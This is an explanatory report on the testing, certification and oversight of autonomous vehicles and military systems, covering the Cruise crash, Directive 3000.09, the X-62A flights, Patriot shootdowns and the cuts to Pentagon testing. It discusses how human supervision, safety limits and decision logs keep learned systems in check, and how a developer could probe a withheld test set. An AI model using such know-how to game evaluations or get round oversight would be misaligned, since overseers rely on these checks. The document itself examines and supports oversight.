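On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the car followed its routine of pulling over and dragged her about 20 feet.

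Cruise met the state's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department later said that it had seen video only up to the first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded in January 2024 that a poor internet connection had probably prevented officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and that Cruise's staff, who knew about the dragging, had never mentioned it.

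The department got a copy of the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service on 24 October. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so the department had in effect moved it back a stage.

The department could act quickly because its rules allowed immediate suspension and it did not have to prove that Cruise's cars crashed more often than people do. One event was enough, because a careful driver who had just hit someone would find out where that person was before moving. But the suspension came three weeks after the crash, and the department relied on Cruise for the evidence. The suspension also applied only in California. Cruise voluntarily stopped its driverless service in other states two days later, and in November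 it recalled 950 cars to correct the software.

The British offence of withholding information and the UN requirement for a data recorder both address this weakness. A recorder helps only if someone outside the company can get the data quickly and knows what to look for. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine, a small sum for a General Motors subsidiary.

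### Judging the design, the company or the driving

Most of these regimes combine several kinds of judgement, but each leans on one.

| What is judged | Main examples | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The design | Aircraft certification with DO-178C, type-approval tests for cars, US federal standards | Can find faults before anyone is at risk | Covers only the requirements somebody wrote, and each update reopens the question |
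| The company's processes | UN Regulation 185, the proposed Part 108 | Can keep up with updates and new conditions | A well-run company can still build a bad machine, and the authority depends on its honesty |
| The driving, against a human standard | The British Act, and California's decision on Cruise | Can condemn harm that nobody listed in advance | The clearest evidence comes after the harm |

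A design test would have revealed the Cruise fault only if somebody had thought to put a dummy under a stopped car. An auditor might have asked how the software decided it was safe to move after a collision, a more general question and so more likely to come up. Nobody needed foresight to apply the human standard, but it could reveal the fault only after the car had dragged someone.

Waiting for such an event is far less acceptable with aircraft, because one can kill everyone aboard, so aviation authorities have good reason to keep examining designs first, even though their method suits learned software badly. Regulators can learn more from cars in service, because cars can stop at the side of the road in most emergencies and companies can run thousands of them. A military supply helicopter fails more like an airliner, but its fleet would be small, and the marines waiting for it to land might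 be the only people who could compare its decisions with a pilot's.

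## What must armed forces show before they field an autonomous system?

The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but exempts unarmed platforms. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A supply helicopter like the one that carried TALOS would need a flight clearance, but the directive wouldn't require anyone to examine how the helicopter chooses where to land, even though a bad choice can kill people.

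### Two reviews for some weapons

Every weapon the directive covers must go through verification, validation and realistic testing. The tests must show that it works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it completes an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off or ask the operator.

Some autonomous weapons also need two approvals, each from three senior officials. Before formal development, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, a similar panel checks that testers have assessed the weapon's reliability in realistic conditions, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. The programme must also have a way to detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data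 or use that could make it fail.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need these reviews. Neither do operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for other weapons in cases of urgent military need. But the waiver clause doesn't cover the section on testing, so a weapon that gets a waiver still has to pass its tests.

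The directive makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it doesn't set a required failure rate. It calls for testing in proportion to the harm an unintended attack could do. It also specifies that minimising failures doesn't mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

The rules for updates depend on engineers being able to list the states a system can be in. Testers must examine any new state, and if the possible moves between states change, they may have to test the whole system again. Costello's landing rules have seven states, so an eighth, such as waiting for people to leave the site, could add as many as 14 new moves. This approach works well for written rules, but a neural network retrained on new pictures could behave quite differently without gaining a state, so testers would have to rely on the directive's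 more general requirement to test changes.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), published in March, dated the directive's latest update to January 2023. By law, the defense secretary must tell Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days, and must now also report waivers. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July, Tan (2026) was still calling for an update to the directive's definitions.

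### Testing with data the developer has not seen

Under the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), testers assess whether troops can accomplish a mission with an autonomous system. The manual isn't limited to weapons, so it could cover an autonomous supply helicopter.

Under the manual, developers and testers use four sets of data. Developers train a model on the first and adjust its settings with the second. They share the third with the testers so both sides evaluate the model consistently. The testers keep the fourth to themselves. It must have no items in common with the others, include unfamiliar conditions, and allow for erroneous inputs.

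Suppose a landing program detects 98% of the obstacles in the shared images but only 85% in the withheld ones. The developer may have tuned the program to the shared images, so 85% is probably a better estimate of how well it will detect obstacles in service. But if the testers report every missed obstacle in detail, the developer can gradually work out what the withheld set contains. The manual suggests expanding this set over time, which would help if the new images are different enough.

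Testers must also find out whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. They could, for example, have marines watch 100 simulated approaches, ten of them to unsafe sites, and count how many unsafe and how many safe approaches the marines stop. That would measure whether the marines' trust matches the system's ability.

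However, the manual excludes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error to improve a score) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It covers a network that learned from labelled pictures to find a refuelling drogue, but not the program that won the AlphaDogfight trials or a language model that directs drones. Other rules on operational testing still apply to the excluded systems, but testers have to work out much of the method themselves.

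### Certifying one task at a time

The Department of Defense guidebook of September 2025 gives non-binding advice on developmental testing. One of its methods, task-based certification, assesses whether a system can perform a task its mission requires, instead of checking each written requirement separately. A system can be certified for a few tasks in limited operations, then for more as it improves, much as people are during training. Tate and colleagues proposed a similar staged licence in 2016.

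Testers first break a mission into tasks and subtasks. They then build realistic scenarios, with threats and unexpected events, and choose measures such as accuracy, safety and time taken. As the system changes, they repeat the tests and adjust the scenarios. If the system hasn't proved trustworthy enough at a task, they don't certify it for that task.

A supply helicopter might need separate certification for taking off, following a route, choosing a site, landing and abandoning an approach. Certifying them separately could let it deliver to surveyed pads before anyone trusts it to choose a site. But passing each task separately doesn't show that it can complete a mission. If it succeeds at each of five tasks 99% of the time, and failures are independent, it completes all five only about 95% of the time. Faults can also arise between tasks. TALOS headed for the trees just after take-off,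 so a team that tested only its landings and cruising flight could have missed the problem. The guidebook recommends testing whole missions as well.

The guidebook acknowledges that scoring complex decisions can be partly subjective. This is a significant weakness, because one reason to replace a commander's opinion is to have a standard that others can check. The guidebook also recommends comparing machines with established standards for human operators, but the tools to do so were still in development.

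Another of its methods is cognitive instrumentation. Engineers build the system to record its sensor readings, its internal picture of the surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. Testers can then change one condition and see where the record starts to differ. They do this to find out whether a failure came from a coding error, a poor algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor.

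When TALOS headed for the trees, such a log would have shown engineers that the problem was the processing delay, which a better lidar wouldn't fix. A log can also show that a system succeeded for the wrong reason, for instance if the software avoided a rock only because it misclassified the rock's shadow as a ditch.

Cognitive instrumentation is costly to build, and the guidebook warns that it can produce more data than testers can handle. The instrumentation also may not make AI components understandable. Testers might have a log of every number inside a neural network when it chose a site and still not know why it chose that site.

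### The British rules

Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, is broader and applies to AI throughout defence, armed or not. The Ministry of Defence published the first part in November 2024. Each defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI, assess the ethical risks of its projects and refer the most serious ones upwards. Project teams must also plan how they will check the system throughout its life.

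A British supply helicopter would therefore get a review that the US directive doesn't require. British military aircraft also need a safety case, although the Nimrod accident showed that a bad one gives little protection. Like the US directive, JSP 936 doesn't set a general failure rate. It relies partly on the judgement of senior people, who decide whether the evidence is good enough and answer for that decision.

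### How learned software flew a fighter

The US Air Force Test Pilot School operates the X-62A, a modified F-16 that learned controllers have flown. Engineers built it to imitate how other aircraft handle, so it already had a way to test control software that nobody fully trusted. If the software exceeds set limits, the aircraft's normal flight controls take over. Safety pilots can also switch the software off.

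DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the US Air Force Test Pilot School first flew learned controllers on the X-62A in December 2022. In September 2023, the aircraft flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finally had the two jets fly towards each other, passing within 2,000 feet at a combined speed of 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to switch off the software during the dogfights.

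Over 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. It could do this safely because the limits and the pilots' authority stayed in place while the controllers changed. But the flights provide little evidence of how reliable any one version was. Even if a single version had flown all 21 without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 13% per flight.

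The flights showed that a learned program can follow combat training rules near another aircraft, which the AlphaDogfight winner had not done in simulation. They did not lead to clearance to fly without safety pilots.

### Who approves a robot wingman?

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is much closer to service, and a special Air Force unit has started giving the aircraft to operators. Search describes test flights in autumn 2025 in which someone was ready to take over the jet and a software expert was on call. Eventually the software may control everything from engine start to return to base except target selection and weapon use. If people keep control of target selection, the aircraft should count as semi-autonomous under the directive. It would then need testing but not the two senior reviews, even though software would do nearly all the flying.

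The Air Force can examine the airframe and basic flight controls much as it would on any other aircraft. The autonomy core is harder to approve because the Air Force wants to use it on different airframes, and approving it on one doesn't show that it is safe on another. Suppose the software keeps one jet inside a patrol area by starting each turn 3 kilometres from the boundary. If a second jet needs 4 kilometres to turn, the same software will take it outside the area.

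Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of manuals for operating the aircraft. Search, who has reviewed them, argues that operators still have no guidance for telling whether surprising behaviour is clever or faulty. His example is a patrol area that loses one corner. A person would fly along the new boundary, but the software might cut across the area to cover more ground. Under current rules, dealing with this could require an amendment to the aircraft's manual or a change at Air Force level, or the problem might go unfixed.

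Search wants a common manual for supervising such software, whatever aircraft it flies. It would rate each task by how likely the software is to fail in the expected conditions and how much attention the operator can spare. He says he could land only one aircraft by joystick, but could potentially manage hundreds on patrols in fixed areas. An operator flying a fighter at full speed might manage only one command every five minutes, so an aircraft that might need correcting within seconds would be a poor choice for that operator, even if someone on the ground could supervise it well.

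He worries that without such guidance, operators under stress will reject anything they don't understand. The Air Force would then have paid for software whose ability to improvise goes unused.

### When operators trusted the Patriot

Trusting an autonomous system too much can be deadly. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot's software tracks and classifies objects in the air, and the system can fire automatically under its crew's supervision.

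On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado returning from a mission as a missile homing in on its radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing the Tornado's crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. A British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery lacked its full communications equipment. The Army had trained the battery's crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

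On 2 April, another misidentification killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre writes that crews had started keeping their launchers on standby to prevent another mistake. When a supposed ballistic missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers readied but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

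The crews had good reason to trust Patriot against missiles. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged that Patriot had probably succeeded in all nine of its engagements with Iraqi ballistic missiles. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among about 60 Patriot units, and the board estimated that the system had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, two shootdowns would be a rate of one in a million. To show that a system does better, testers would need about three million encounters without a mistake.

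A supervised system that defends a base against missiles, as Patriot does, would not normally need the directive's senior reviews today. That exemption presumably seems safe because an operator is present. But supervision did little to protect the Tornado's crew, because the Patriot operators had a minute to decide and had been told to trust the machine.

### Fewer testers and less oversight

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to drop functions that the law does not require. The order left it with 30 civilians, 15 service members and a senior leader, about half its previous staff. Senator Jack Reed called the cut reckless and warned that the office might be unable to oversee critical programmes adequately.

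The services run most tests themselves, so a smaller central office doesn't necessarily mean they test less. But this office approves operational test plans for major programmes, and the directive makes it responsible for standards on collecting data after fielding. Those duties matter more if weapons enter service earlier and developers keep updating the weapons afterwards.

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy listed testing and certification among the obstacles to rapid fielding, set up a board that can waive requirements not set by law, and described moving too slowly as riskier than imperfect alignment (AI that doesn't fully do what people intend). Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so a secretary can change it without asking Congress.

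National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a September 2026 order for a small office to plan a military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The office will also try out a way of buying such systems that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A Senate defence bill would create a similar command with authority over its own operational testing. That could bring testers closer to users, but could also make it harder for testers to fail a system their commander wants.

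In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined weapon testing in general. It reported that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability, compared with about 10 years for a similar group in 2019. Programmes often blame delays on problems found in testing, but GAO says many programmes start with unrealistic assumptions that testing then exposes.

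GAO recommended involving testers earlier, testing in repeated cycles, using up-to-date digital models of the weapon and getting regular feedback from users. The department fully accepted seven of its 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. GAO had not assessed a November 2025 order from Hegseth to reduce test oversight. GAO's findings support faster development, but they give little support to the idea of achieving it through less independent checking.

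### Field early and learn?

The Pentagon's leaders argue that delay also leads to deaths. A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 applies this argument to counter-drone weapons, not all of which are autonomous. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials will grant interim or time-limited approval while the longer paperwork continues. The services must use one another's evidence, and may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the department issued a corrected copy of the memo in November.

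The argument is strong for a base under attack. Suppose the base faces four drone attacks a month, its present defences stop 70% of them, and a new weapon would stop 90%. Six more months of testing would then mean about five extra hits from 24 attacks. A fault in the weapon would have to be quite dangerous to justify that delay. For a supply helicopter in peacetime, the same delay might do almost no harm, because human crews can make the deliveries.

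Advocates of speed also argue that adversaries may leave them little choice. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems", though these raise serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

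John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army, takes a more cautious view. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that supervising an automated weapon takes expertise, and that the Army had not trained crews well enough to provide it. He also reported that Patriot's trouble classifying aircraft had shown up in testing before the war. If so, the Army had a chance to learn from the problem before anyone died and didn't act on it. Armed forces can learn from fielding a weapon early only if someone records its mistakes and has the authority to suspend its use until engineers fix them.

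Patriot also suggests that test evidence from one site may not be enough for another. A counter-drone weapon might pass its tests at an isolated desert base, then move to one beside a busy airfield. The weapon and the enemy drones could be the same, but many more friendly aircraft would be at risk. The rule against repeating safety reviews should be safe if officials treat the airfield as a material change, but if they consider only the weapon and the threat, they could repeat the conditions that made Patriot dangerous.

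### Are language models reliable enough?

In February 2026, the department and the AI company Anthropic had a dispute over how the armed forces could use the company's models. The department wanted them available for all lawful uses. Anthropic refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier AI systems were not reliable enough for that purpose. He said the company had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable, but that the department had not accepted. The department's spokesman said it did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement.

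Amodei's statement included no test results from weapons, so it is a developer's judgement about the kind of product it makes. But Anthropic had a commercial reason to claim the opposite, which makes the judgement more credible. The Department of Defense would also have had trouble refuting it with its own procedures, because its manual on operational testing leaves out generative AI.

### A bill to put the reviews into law

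In June 2026, Reed and another Democratic senator, Chris Coons, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* in the US Senate. The bill would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, so a secretary could no longer drop those requirements by changing department policy. It would extend the reviews beyond weapons to AI that supports operations, and require the first review before prototyping. It would also ban the use of AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

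In other respects, the bill requires less than the directive. One under secretary would carry out both reviews and would consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs only on the second. The directive requires three officials to agree each time. The bill also keeps the exemptions for unarmed platforms and for supervised defences against missile attacks, so it would not have required a review of either TALOS or Patriot.

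One of its exceptions concerns weapons that no operator watches continuously. The secretary could use such a weapon after a review found it safer and more reliable for its purpose than supervised alternatives, provided no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. The comparison is sensible because Patriot shows that supervision doesn't always make a weapon safer. Testers would have to try both kinds of weapon in the same scenarios, including ones in which supervising operators make mistakes.

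Each approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar" variant. If developers updated the software every month, one approval could cover 36 versions. The bill would require tests after changes to confirm that critical safety features still worked, but someone would also have to compare each new version with the one the reviewers approved. If they compared it only with the previous month's version, every update could look minor even as the changes added up to a weapon that nobody had reviewed.
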